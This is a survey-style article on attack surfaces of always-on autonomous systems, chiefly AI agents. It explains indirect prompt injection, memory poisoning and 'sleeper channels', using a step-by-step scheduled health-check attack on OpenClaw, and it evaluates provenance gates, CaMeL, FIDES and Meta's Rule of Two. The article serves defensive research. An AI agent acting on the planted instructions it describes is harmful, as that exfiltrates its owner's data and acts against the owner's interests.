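# Security of Always-On Autonomous and Intelligent Systems: Attack Surfaces and the Shortage of Applied Security Research

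## Always-on systems and their attack surface

An always-on autonomous or intelligent system is a computer system that runs continuously, takes in data from outside and can act without a person starting each action. Examples include automated vehicles, drones, voice assistants and AI agents that run day and night on their owner's server. People use these systems so that they don't have to watch them, so an attack can run from start to finish unobserved.

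The IEEE uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" more broadly, to include systems that do not run continuously. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* (first edition, 2019) uses the phrase instead of "AI", which the initiative considers vague. It applies the phrase to physical robots, including driverless cars, and to software such as medical diagnosis systems, personal assistants and chat bots. A later IEEE position statement, *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS)* (2023), defines them more briefly as machine-based systems that can influence their environment by producing an output for a given set of objectives. Both definitions cover a diagnosis program that a doctor closes after use, although it is not always-on.

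### Three examples

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending mail or running commands. For example, an owner might host an agent on a home computer and give it access to a mail account, a chat application, a folder of files and a scheduler (a program that starts tasks at set times). Before the owner wakes, the scheduler starts the agent, which reads the night's mail, drafts replies and files the attachments. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such agents, describes them as working in a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

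An automated vehicle is a network of computers. According to *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023), one vehicle has 70 to 100 electronic control units and over 100 million lines of code from numerous companies. It takes in camera images, satellite positions, messages from other vehicles and software updates.

A voice assistant is a speaker with a microphone that waits for a wake word, interprets the speech that follows and then plays music, places an order or unlocks a door. Its microphone picks up anything audible in the room, including the television.

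### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security engineers classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *CIA Triad* (2024), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines confidentiality as keeping to authorised restrictions on who may see or disclose information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. If a stranger obtains the home owner's mail, the agent has failed on confidentiality. A message sent in the owner's name that the owner did not want sent is a failure of integrity, and an agent stuck in an endless loop is a failure of availability. Dehghantanha also describes "Denial of Cash", in which the attacker makes the agent run up its owner's bills. Hamad and Steinhorst stress that a security fault in a vehicle can injure someone, a harm these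 three categories leave out.

The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has nearly the same wording and adds points where an attacker can cause an effect. The home agent's surface includes the mailbox, the chat application, every web page it opens, its settings page and any skill (an add-on that gives the agent a new ability). It also includes outgoing mail, because stolen data can leave that way. For drones and vehicles, *Securing the “Operations” Environment*, a plan from TAS Security, a research programme led by Lancaster University, separates mission, control and communication surfaces. The programme argues that existing work secures specific functions, which does not establish the threat to the whole system.

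A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what the defender trusts. NIST's *threat modeling* entry treats the exercise as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. Dehghantanha distinguishes five attackers:

- an outsider with no special access;
- someone who controls content that the agent will read;
- a supplier of a tampered component;
- an insider;
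- whoever has taken over a service on which the agent relies.

In one possible threat model for the home agent, the attacker can send mail to the owner but has no password, and the owner trusts the operating system and every installed skill. A defence that works under this model may do nothing against a tampered skill, so calling a system secure means little without stating the threat model.

Indirect prompt injection is the most common attack in work on AI agents. An attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. The same flaw allows SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

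Dehghantanha illustrates the steps with a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant fetches the description as part of its task, the line enters the model's context beside the user's request, and the model may pass the command to its tools. The attacker doesn't need an account on the user's machine. The assistant has become a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves.

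Applied security research tests attacks or defences on complete systems in, or close to, the conditions in which people use them. It includes sending a thousand hostile messages by mail to a running agent with its memory, permissions and scheduler in place, but not sending them to a bare language model, though that is also useful work. Testing the whole system as it does its job is called system-level evaluation, and it is difficult to arrange. For vehicles, Hamad and Steinhorst list confidentiality rights, vulnerability disclosure, hardware costs and legal requirements among the obstacles to producing realistic attack data. They suggest simulated vehicles as a substitute, though simulated data is itself difficult to validate. That the field as a whole has too little applied research is a separate claim, and checking it takes literature reviews and surveys of practitioners.

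### What continuous operation gives an attacker

By contrast, a person opens a file converter, uses it once and closes it. An attacker who sends a malicious file gets one attempt, while the user is at the screen. If the attempt fails, the program exits and usually keeps nothing.

Attackers have more time to act when no user is watching the system. If the home agent takes a wrong action at two in the morning, it can go unnoticed until the household wakes up. Vehicle makers partly make up for the lack of a user watching with security operations centres, where experts analyse incidents from many vehicles. Hamad and Steinhorst doubt that these centres can respond fast enough for a moving vehicle, because they depend on a stable connection, which the attack itself may cut, and sometimes take days or weeks to handle an incident, even when the compromised component is critical. They want the vehicle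 to handle part of the response itself. This requires software that can judge risk on the spot, because false satellite positions matter far less in a parking lot than on a highway.

An always-on system constantly takes in untrusted input, which gives an attacker repeated chances to attack it. Anyone who knows the owner's address can write to the agent's mailbox, and a vehicle has to process whatever its sensors detect on the road. Checking who sent a message and whether anyone altered it helps, but it doesn't stop every attack. Hamad and Steinhorst describe a delay attack on the Precision Time Protocol, which keeps the clocks of connected machines in step. The attacker delays selected timing messages without altering them, so the receiving clock is wrong even though every message is genuine.

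Persistent state is the memory, instructions, settings, schedules, and installed skills that a system keeps between tasks and uses later. It lets the effect of an attack outlast the input that caused it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with a stateless model, which takes one input and gives one output, and argues that filters on input and output are enough for the stateless case. This overstates the protection filters offer, since NIST describes them as open to attack themselves. The contrast still holds, because a filter that examines today's input does not check what entered the agent's memory three weeks ago.

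Chu says that a web document corrupted an agent's memory in production and had effects weeks later, but the account names no system or date and only describes what such a document can do. The MINJA experiment, which Chu cites, is stronger evidence. An attacker who could only send queries planted entries in an agent's memory with a success rate of 98.2%, though that figure does not measure any later harm. An attack is a sleeper channel when an always-on agent stores untrusted input that takes effect later by another route, with no attacker present.

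The home agent has standing access to its owner's mail account and files, granted in advance so that it would not have to ask. An attacker who can steer the agent can use those permissions without seeing a password. Each step may look proper by itself, because the agent is allowed to read files and to send mail, but an attacker can steal data by making it read a file and then mail the contents. Chu calls such attacks emergent because the harm arises from a combination of authorised actions. The possible damage depends on how widely the owner granted access, and Dehghantanha lists over-broad access tokens as a typical precondition for moving from one connected service to the next.

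Attackers can exploit a long-lived system through old flaws or through the updates meant to fix them. The WannaCry ransomware spread through a flaw for which a patch already existed, because many users had not installed it. Hamad and Steinhorst use the case to ask how a vehicle with parts from many suppliers, and no person on hand to manage updates, could do better. Many low-end devices cannot take updates over the air. Yet a system that accepts updates automatically will also accept a malicious one if the attacker controls the supplier's channel. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment and that new attacks can change the result, so a device that passed its tests at launch may be easy to attack some years later even if its code has not changed.

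### Ordinary weaknesses and AI-specific ones

Much of this attack surface has little to do with AI. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, offers a workable rule for classifying weaknesses. A weakness is an AI weakness if it arises only because AI is present, and a software weakness if it would persist without any AI. Some weaknesses belong to both groups.

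Under this rule, weak logins and unencrypted connections are software weaknesses, while small changes to an input that cause a model to produce errors are an AI weakness. Late security patches and poorly protected interfaces count as both. The assessment lists inadequate input checking twice, as a software weakness when an attacker inserts commands into a database query and as an AI weakness when the commands go into a model. It classifies insider threats only as an AI weakness, which is unconvincing because they existed long before machine learning.

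The home agent's ordinary weaknesses include a port (a numbered network entrance) left open to the internet, a stolen access key and unpatched software. An attacker who finds the settings page open without a password doesn't need prompt injection, and internet scans can count such pages. Other cases combine ordinary software flaws with prompt injection. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 frameworks for building agents, all of which allowed remote code execution, where an outsider runs their own commands on the machine. Other software has flaws of this type too, but in an agent an attacker can exploit them by getting a hostile sentence to the model.

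An owner can fix some weaknesses by closing a port, replacing a key or installing a patch. Nobody has a comparable fix for a model's tendency to follow instructions in the content it reads. NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output.

### The arithmetic of exposure

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk for a system that runs all year. Suppose each hostile input succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One input fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

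1 − (1 − p)^n.

Let the home agent receive 5 hostile inputs a day for 300 days, so that n = 1,500. These are assumed numbers, for illustration.

| Success rate per input (p) | Chance of at least one success in 1,500 inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 78% |
| 0.01% | about 14% |

If each hostile input has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends about five a day has even odds of at least one success after about 693 inputs, or some 139 days. Resisting 999 out of 1,000 attacks in a test is therefore much less reassuring for this agent than for a program that receives one hostile file a year.

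Repeated attempts are often not independent, because the same attack tends to work every time or never. Suppose an attacker sends one message 1,500 times to an agent that always responds to it the same way. If there is a 0.1% chance that the message is one that works, the risk after 1,500 copies is still 0.1%, not the 78% that independent attempts would give. Real agents fall between these two cases, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness and the surrounding mail changes from day to day. The number of different attacks is often a better value for n than the number of messages. If the attacker sends ten different attacks 150 times each to an agent that always responds the same way, the chance that at least one works is about 1% at p = 0.1%.

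For a single agent, then, this kind of repetition makes the formula too pessimistic. Across many agents, the same dependence is dangerous because they can all be compromised at once. If 1,000 identical agents receive the message, an average of one is compromised whether or not their outcomes are independent. With full dependence, however, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that none is compromised and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all are. Some attacks do carry over in this way. NIST describes universal attacks, which work across separate queries, and transferable attacks, which work on models other than the one on which the attacker found them.

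The value of p also changes. An attacker who sees which messages fail can write better ones, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may start from a much higher p. Defenders can make the same mistake of assuming independence when they add a second filter and multiply the two failure rates. NIST warns that detection systems built on language models may have failures correlated with those of the model they monitor. In that case, a message that successfully attacks the agent is more likely than average to evade the detector.

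### Kinds of evidence

Determining how dangerous these weaknesses are requires more than one method. Design analysis, which means reading a system's code and documents, can show that a path exists from untrusted input to a harmful action, but not how often an attack would succeed. A proof can rule out every attack of a defined class if the real system matches the proof's assumptions. Experiments can measure success rates, but only for the versions, attacks and conditions tested. Scans, audits and incident reports show how many systems in actual use are exposed, but cover only the attacks that people noticed. Literature reviews show what researchers have studied, and practitioner surveys show what the people who build and run these systems say they lack.

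## Design analysis: attacks stored now and triggered later

Several popular AI agents are open source, so outsiders can analyse their design from the code alone. Much of this work consists of looking for a fault that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988.

### The confused deputy

Hardy tells a story, which he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into executable form) and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had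 permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence to write to the system directory and the customer's permissions. The compiler had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a given write. Banning all output to the system directory would have blocked legitimate requests, and banning only writes to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

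Hardy's own answer is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. A customer who knows only the billing file's name cannot supply a capability for it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition, in terms of programming languages, of a program free of such attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted data not influence trusted data.

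### An agent with its owner's authority

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are programs that run an always-on AI agent under its owner's identity. A single process handles messages, memory, skills, schedules and shell commands (text commands to the operating system). When a stranger's email leads the agent to send a file, the operating system and the mail provider check whether the owner may send it, because they have no separate identity for the stranger. As at Tymshare, the outsider supplies a name, here an address or a file name, and the deputy uses its permission to act on it.

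The problem is harder to fix in an agent than it was in the compiler. The name of the debugging file reached the compiler at a known point in the program, so a programmer could attach the customer's authority to it there. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes how OpenClaw assembles the model's input at run time from system prompts, lists of tools, skills, workspace files and session information. Outside content enters the same text. No line of code marks the point where a sentence from an email leads the model to issue a command, and a way to choose between authorities helps little if the model has to make the choice. Capabilities would still limit the damage, because an agent without a capability for an outside address cannot send anything to it. But people who set up an agent to answer their mail usually want it to write to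 new addresses.

Chu describes the same fault as a reversed ranking of trust. An agent should trust its developer most, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and the environment least, which includes web pages and tool results. According to Chu, most agents trust the environment highly, and this "principal trust inversion" is the common cause of all the attacks on tool use in a survey of 116 papers.

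### Sleeper channels

At Tymshare the hostile request and the damage occurred in the same run of the compiler, but persistent state lets an attacker separate them. The May 2026 design analysis of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent that introduced the term "sleeper channel" distinguishes two moments. At T0 the system takes in untrusted input through one of its surfaces and stores it in some form. At T1 the stored input takes effect through a different surface. The attacker does not have to be present after T0. An email that makes the agent forward a file immediately is ordinary indirect prompt injection rather than a sleeper channel, because nothing has to survive in storage.

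The analysis sorts these attacks along two axes. One is the place of storage:

- the context window, which is the text the model has before it and normally lasts no longer than the session;
- long-term memory, which the agent consults in later sessions;
- a skill, which the agent loads when a task seems to call for it;
- a file, such as a configuration file or an ordinary document;
- a schedule, where the entry itself sets the time at which it will take effect.

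The other axis is how far an attack's intake is separated from its effect. The two can occur in different sessions or through different channels, as when an input arrives by mail and takes effect later in a chat. A stranger can send the input and the owner can trigger it. The execution context can also change, from a conversation that someone might be reading to a background job that nobody reads. A single attack may cross several of these boundaries.

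Together the axes form a matrix. For the home agent, three of its cells might look like this:

- *Memory, different session.* An email says that a supplier has new bank details, and the agent makes a note. Three weeks later the owner asks it to pay the supplier.
- *Skill, different actor.* A web page recommends a method of filing expenses that includes sending a copy elsewhere. The agent saves the method as a skill, and another member of the household later asks for an expense report.
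- *Schedule, different execution context.* A message leads the agent to create a nightly task. The task runs in the background, with no chat window in which the owner would see what it does.

In each of these, the harmful step looks like normal service. Chu notes that the injection appears as an ordinary memory write and the exploitation as an ordinary memory read, and that no single session contains evidence of both. If the actor also changes, even checking whether the owner asked for the action won't stop the attack, because the owner did ask. Some sleeper channels are also self-state attacks, in which someone corrupts an agent's memory, instructions or settings through the agent's legitimate write permissions.

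The storage can be as simple as a plain text file. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such files in an agent of this type. The software loads the first, a memory file, into the model's context at the start of every session. The second lists standing tasks, and a timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to read the list and carry out the tasks. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can't write to either file, but can put text into an email, a web page or a document and then leaves. The agent writes to the files itself, with the same tool it uses for legitimate notes and tasks.

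Files that nobody thinks of as memory can also store an attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), a study of the files that skills leave behind, points out that a later agent may see only the finished file and not the skill that produced its contents. It reports successful attacks across sessions in all ten file formats it covers. Protecting only a folder labelled "memory" would therefore leave much of the storage axis open.

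### The scheduled health check

The May 2026 analysis follows one case in detail through OpenClaw's code. The case is easiest to understand as a series of decisions about trust:

1. A stranger's email recommends a daily health check for the system and gives a web address for its reports. OpenClaw treats the email as outside content and attaches a warning for the model. At this point the system distrusts the right thing.
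2. The agent saves a note about the email in its memory. The stranger's proposal is now part of what the agent remembers, and the scheduler has no rule that depends on where a note came from.
3. Later the owner asks the agent to set up the health check that the email mentioned. The owner remembers a useful suggestion and probably not the address in it.
4. The agent recalls the note and creates a recurring job, using the stranger's address as the destination for the reports. The scheduler trusts the agent, whose request is in the proper form.
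5. The job runs every day and sends its results to the attacker, who has done nothing since sending the email.

This has the same structure as Hardy's story. The owner authorised a health check, the stranger named the destination, and the agent combined the two under the owner's authority. Asking whether a human wanted the job would not expose the attack, because the owner did request the health check, so the owner would have to look at the destination.

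The attack works only if the owner has set up the agent to accept mail from strangers, keep notes on that mail and have access to a scheduler that can deliver results to an outside web address. Some other scenarios in the analysis require more. One that works through skills needs a setting, off by default, that lets the agent write to its workspace. The health check also needs the owner to make the right request, which no configuration can guarantee.

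The analysis covers one fixed version of OpenClaw from April 2026. It identifies the code that wraps outside content in a warning and the code that accepts a scheduled job with a web address for its results. OpenClaw's existing approval check looks at the visible text of a command but not at the origin of the data behind it, so it would let the job through. Thirteen automated checks confirm that the cited lines, including those for two other scenarios, are at the stated locations. These checks would fail if the code changed, but they establish only that the lines exist.

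Reading the source code cannot show whether the model will write the note or copy the address into the job. The authors tested the copying step in a small trial but did not run the whole chain on a live installation. They only sketch three further scenarios, which they say need deeper tracing. They also propose a defence, a gate outside the model that checks the provenance of each action, and prove a theorem about it.

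### Where layered surveys put these attacks

Reviewers of the wider literature have tried to map the whole attack surface of agents by dividing it into layers. Chu uses seven layers, and Xu and Chen use four. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three tiers of increasing autonomy: an agent that reasons, an agent that acts, and a society of agents. The table shows where each scheme puts four common attacks.

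| Attack | Chu | Xu and Chen | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in outside content | Tool execution | Context and instruction | Cognitive |
| Poisoned memory | Memory | State and persistence | Cognitive |
| Misuse of a tool | Tool execution | Tool and action | Execution |
| One agent misleading others | Coordination | Ecosystem and automation | Collective |

All three schemes separate what an agent takes in or remembers from what it does with its tools, and in all three an attack can start in one layer and cause harm in another. They agree less on how to classify an attack. Chu classifies indirect prompt injection by its route of entry, Xu and Chen by the text it corrupts, and Zhang and colleagues by the faculty it misleads, so an engineer who wants to know which component to fix will get three answers. Surveys of one young field draw on much of the same literature,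 so the points on which the schemes agree are not independently confirmed.

Sleeper channels fit none of the schemes neatly. Zhang and colleagues place memory corruption in the first tier and confused deputy attacks in the second, but the health check is both. Xu and Chen's layers follow the stages of an attack, which enters through the context, acts through a tool, persists in the agent's state and spreads through connected systems. The health check doesn't follow this order, because the text reaches memory before the agent does anything harmful, and the harmful act is to create more stored state.

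Chu comes closest, with a second dimension for the time between an attack's arrival and its effect. Its four classes are within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions, and not bounded by sessions, as when someone has planted the behaviour in the model's weights. However, an attack counts as cross-session only if it writes to memory, and a scheduled job can outlive a session without doing so. Dehghantanha instead records where the effects of each kind of attack persist. The list includes memory, the workspace, a search index and the channel that delivers updates, so it overlaps with the storage axis. It also includes access tokens, which differ from sleeper channels because the attacker has to come back to use a stolen token.

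Layers are meant to show where defences should go. Chu's proposition is that a defence that reads only one layer's data cannot detect an attack whose payload lies entirely in another layer. This follows almost directly from Chu's definition of the layers, under which their data do not overlap. The health check isn't confined to one layer. The stranger's address appears first in an email, then in a memory note and finally in a request to the scheduler, so a defence at any of the three points could in principle catch it. At the third point, though, the defence would need a record that the address came from a stranger, and the request doesn't include one.

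### What a path in the code can prove

A path in the code is good evidence of what a system allows. If a scheduler accepts jobs without checking where their contents came from, anyone can confirm this by reading the same lines. The path also shows, before any attack, which repairs would be incomplete. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the same point about a larger scenario, in which a single message activates dormant instructions in many agents at once. Removing the message does not clean a memory it has already reached, and replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place. Repairs to the health check can be incomplete in the same way, since deleting the email leaves the note and deleting the note leaves the job.

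Matsuoka also proposes rules for separating whether an attack is feasible from how often it happens. He sorts evidence into four levels (controlled experiments, observations of real systems, confirmed incidents and hypotheses) and grades each link in an attack chain rather than the chain as a whole. Even if every link has been demonstrated in a laboratory, he still treats the chain as an assembled scenario until a single observation covers all of it. He found no such public observation of his own scenario up to 5 August 2026. The health check does not fit this scale well. It is more than a hypothesis because the code can be read, but the evidence does not include a run of the complete attack on an unmodified system.

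The paper sets out a position and a design, and leaves success rates, the effectiveness of the defence and its overhead to a later study with a preregistered plan. The plan calls for at least 200 runs per condition, with 50 harmless exchanges between the planted input and the measurement. The results do not seem to have appeared as of October 2026.

Other groups have meanwhile measured related attacks, and their work shows how much a code path leaves open. Xu and colleagues split the probability of harm into two factors:

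P(harm) = P(stored) × P(triggered | stored)

Reading the code can show that both factors can be above zero. For attacks through the timed task list, Xu and colleagues found that the first factor ranged from 3.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 93.3% with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a 28-fold difference in risk with the same agent software and the same 30 attacks. The health check would need a third factor, the chance that the owner asks for it. In tests of poisoned memory, Xu and colleagues always supplied a suitable follow-up request, which is sensible in an experiment but doesn't measure how often owners make one.

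A fair test must also check that the harm comes from the stored text rather than the conversation in which it arrived. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes one way to do this with OpenClaw. The experimenters plant the text in one run and keep only the workspace files. They start the second run in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with a new process and no conversation history, so any harm in that run must have come through the files.

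Findings from source code also go out of date quickly. The health-check analysis describes OpenClaw as of April 2026, and OpenClaw's undated documentation now describes memory that records whether each entry came from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source. This label is stored outside the text, so writing a false claim of ownership into a note doesn't change its label. When the agent periodically condenses its memory, the software leaves out entries from untrusted sources. According to the documentation, a tool with the necessary access can still write to the files directly. These changes affect the second step of the health check, the saved note. Determining whether the scheduler would still accept the stranger's address would require examining the current code.

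## Proofs: defences that track where data came from

In the health-check attack, by the time the stranger's address reached the scheduler, the system no longer had a record that it came from an email. Information-flow control keeps such a record by attaching a label to every piece of data and checking the labels before the data can have an effect. This defence does not have to recognise an attack. Its designers argue, sometimes with a formal proof, that a whole class of attacks cannot succeed as long as certain assumptions hold.

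### Denning's rule for combining data

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the theory in 1976. Every object in the computer belongs to a security class, and a flow relation states which classes may pass information to which others. When a program computes a value from several objects, the value belongs to the lowest class into which all of them may flow. If the classes are sets of labels, this is the union:

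label(f(a, b)) = label(a) ∪ label(b)

Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial data carries both labels and may go only to places cleared for at least those two. In the home agent, the labels would name sources, so a summary of the owner's notes and a stranger's email would carry both people's labels. Rewriting the summary would not remove either label. Because the flow relation is transitive, checking each step also checks every sequence of steps.

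A program can reveal a value without copying it. Suppose b is not zero and a program runs the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow, calls a direct copy an explicit flow, and requires a secure system to control both. Modern defences for AI agents mostly control only explicit flows.

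### The provenance gate

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, the paper that introduced the term "sleeper channel", apply Denning's rule to always-on agents. Their gate is ordinary software between the model and its tools, and it works in five steps:

1. *Intake.* The software labels each incoming item with its channel, the person it came from and that person's device. The owner decides which people and devices to trust. The model cannot edit the labels.
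2. *Propagation.* Whatever the agent derives from labelled items inherits all their labels. This applies to memory notes, skills and summaries of earlier conversation. It also applies to the text with which the model calls a tool, so the model cannot remove a stranger's label by paraphrasing the stranger's words.
3. *Classification.* The gate acts on a closed list of consequential actions, such as sending a message, creating a skill, changing the schedule or writing a file outside a scratch area. The criterion is that the effect leaves the agent's process, outlasts the session or changes something that someone else will later read. The gate refuses any other operation that changes the system's state.
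4. *Collecting the sources.* The gate does not try to work out which sentence influenced the model. It counts everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began, together with the details of the action itself.
5. *Decision.* The action runs if every source is trusted or if the owner has approved that exact action. An approval contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the action, including its destination. It expires after a set time and works only once.

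The paper's table of actions omits saving a memory note, although the note outlasts the session and saving it therefore meets the general criterion for inclusion. The software labels and stores the note, and the gate applies when the agent tries to act on its contents.

For the scheduled health check, the sources include the owner's request and the saved note. The note still has the email sender's label, so the gate stops the job from being created even though the owner asked for it.

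### The theorem and its seven assumptions

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every consequential action the gate lets through meets one of two conditions. Either all its sources are trusted, or a trusted person approved precisely that action with a valid, unused approval. The proof needs seven assumptions:

- *Complete mediation:* every read or write of anything the model can see passes through one of ten checkpoints in the software.
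- *Reliable labels:* labels come from an authenticated source, and the model has no means of changing them.
- *Complete causes:* the software can list everything that contributed to an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
- *A separate approval channel:* approvals arrive only through a hardware-secured companion device to which the model cannot write.
- *Genuine approvals:* each approval has an unforgeable signature, which the software verifies itself.
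- *Single use:* the software keeps a permanent record of used approvals, so that nobody can use one twice, even in two simultaneous requests.
- *Sound fingerprints:* an attacker cannot find two actions with the same fingerprint, and one action always produces the same fingerprint.

The proof is short because the gate's rule is almost the same as the conclusion, so most of the difficulty is in building a system that satisfies the assumptions. The theorem does not guarantee that an approved action is harmless. If the owner approved the health check without noticing the address, the attack would succeed and the theorem would still be true.

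The published working version of the gate comes with 42 automated tests. Of these, 23 exercise the decision rules, for example by trying to reuse an approval, and three replay the attack on a simulated agent. Another 13 are the checks on OpenClaw's source code used in the design analysis. The last three connect the gate to stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw's scheduler. In these tests, the gate refuses the stranger's job and admits one that comes from the owner alone.

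These last tests cover five of the ten checkpoints. The other five include those for shell commands, file writes and outgoing messages, actions an attacker would need for many other kinds of theft or damage. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the gate on a live agent, so it is unknown how often it would block or delay tasks.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The gate lets the model read untrusted text and then restricts what the agent may do. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, try to keep that text away from the model that makes the plan. Both build on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a planning model sees the user's request but not the untrusted content. The content stays in named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. When a task requires reading a variable, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads it.

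In CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, the planner writes its plan as code. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes how a structured interpreter then runs the code and enforces rules on which data may reach which tool. If the owner asks the agent to send the latest invoice to the accountant, the code fetches the invoice and sends it. Instructions hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the planner has already written the plan.

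A fixed plan alone would not stop the health check, because the owner's request calls for a scheduled job and the email supplies only the address. Stopping it depends on the interpreter's rules about where the address may come from.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result is less trusted or more confidential than what is already in the planner's context. The planner may open a variable, but from then on its whole context counts as untrusted, which limits what it can do next. The planner can also query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, a query about whether an email contains a meeting request can be limited to a yes or a no. An attacker who controls that answer controls only one bit,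 which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can reasonably allow the planner to act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 20 against a simple defence that removes unneeded tools at the start, and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. None succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

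| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, averaged over the four environments. For someone who now runs an unprotected agent, comparing FIDES with the first column is more useful, and on that comparison average completion falls from 84% to 50%. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and with its checks off it was 6.3 points behind the unprotected agent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle variables better.

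*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES reduce completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%, which is less than the GPT-4o figures for FIDES. CaMeL also needs policies written for each kind of task. *Evolution Under Fire* left it out of one comparison because a generic substitute could not faithfully represent its interpreter and benchmark-specific policies. To use CaMeL with a home agent, an owner would need someone to write policies for mail, files and schedules.

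FIDES's perfect security score also depends on how the experimenters labelled the data. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This is a sensible way to test the mechanism, but a real owner doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

### A design rule without a proof

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that a developer can apply without building any labels. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

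- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. In Meta's example, an attacker uses a spam message to try to turn an email assistant against its owner. The developer can restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders (removing A), keep private data away from it (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (restricting C).

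The home agent has all three properties, so under this rule it needs supervision. Splitting its work into sessions would help only if nothing untrusted passed between them. The agent could read strangers' mail in one session, where it cannot send anything, and answer the owner's correspondence in another, which receives no new mail from strangers. But a note saved in the first session would carry the stranger's text into the second. To apply the rule, a developer would have to treat that note as untrustworthy input, which requires a record of where it came from. For a coding agent with properties B and C, Meta proposes filtering data by author.

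Meta claims that the framework deterministically reduces the severity of security risks, and supports this with examples rather than a proof. Its post does not present the rule as sufficient, and also recommends further layers of defence and giving each program as little access as possible. Maloyan and Namiot use the rule in an extension of their gate, in which each skill has a signed list of the actions it may attempt.

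### Meeting the assumptions in a running product

Complete mediation is hard to achieve in an agent that runs shell commands and third-party skills. A skill that calls the operating system directly, or a browser plug-in that keeps its own data, can bypass every checkpoint. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this and require a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach) around the whole agent. Their software also treats unlabelled data as untrusted, which handles such data when it reaches the gate but does not stop a program that bypasses the gate.

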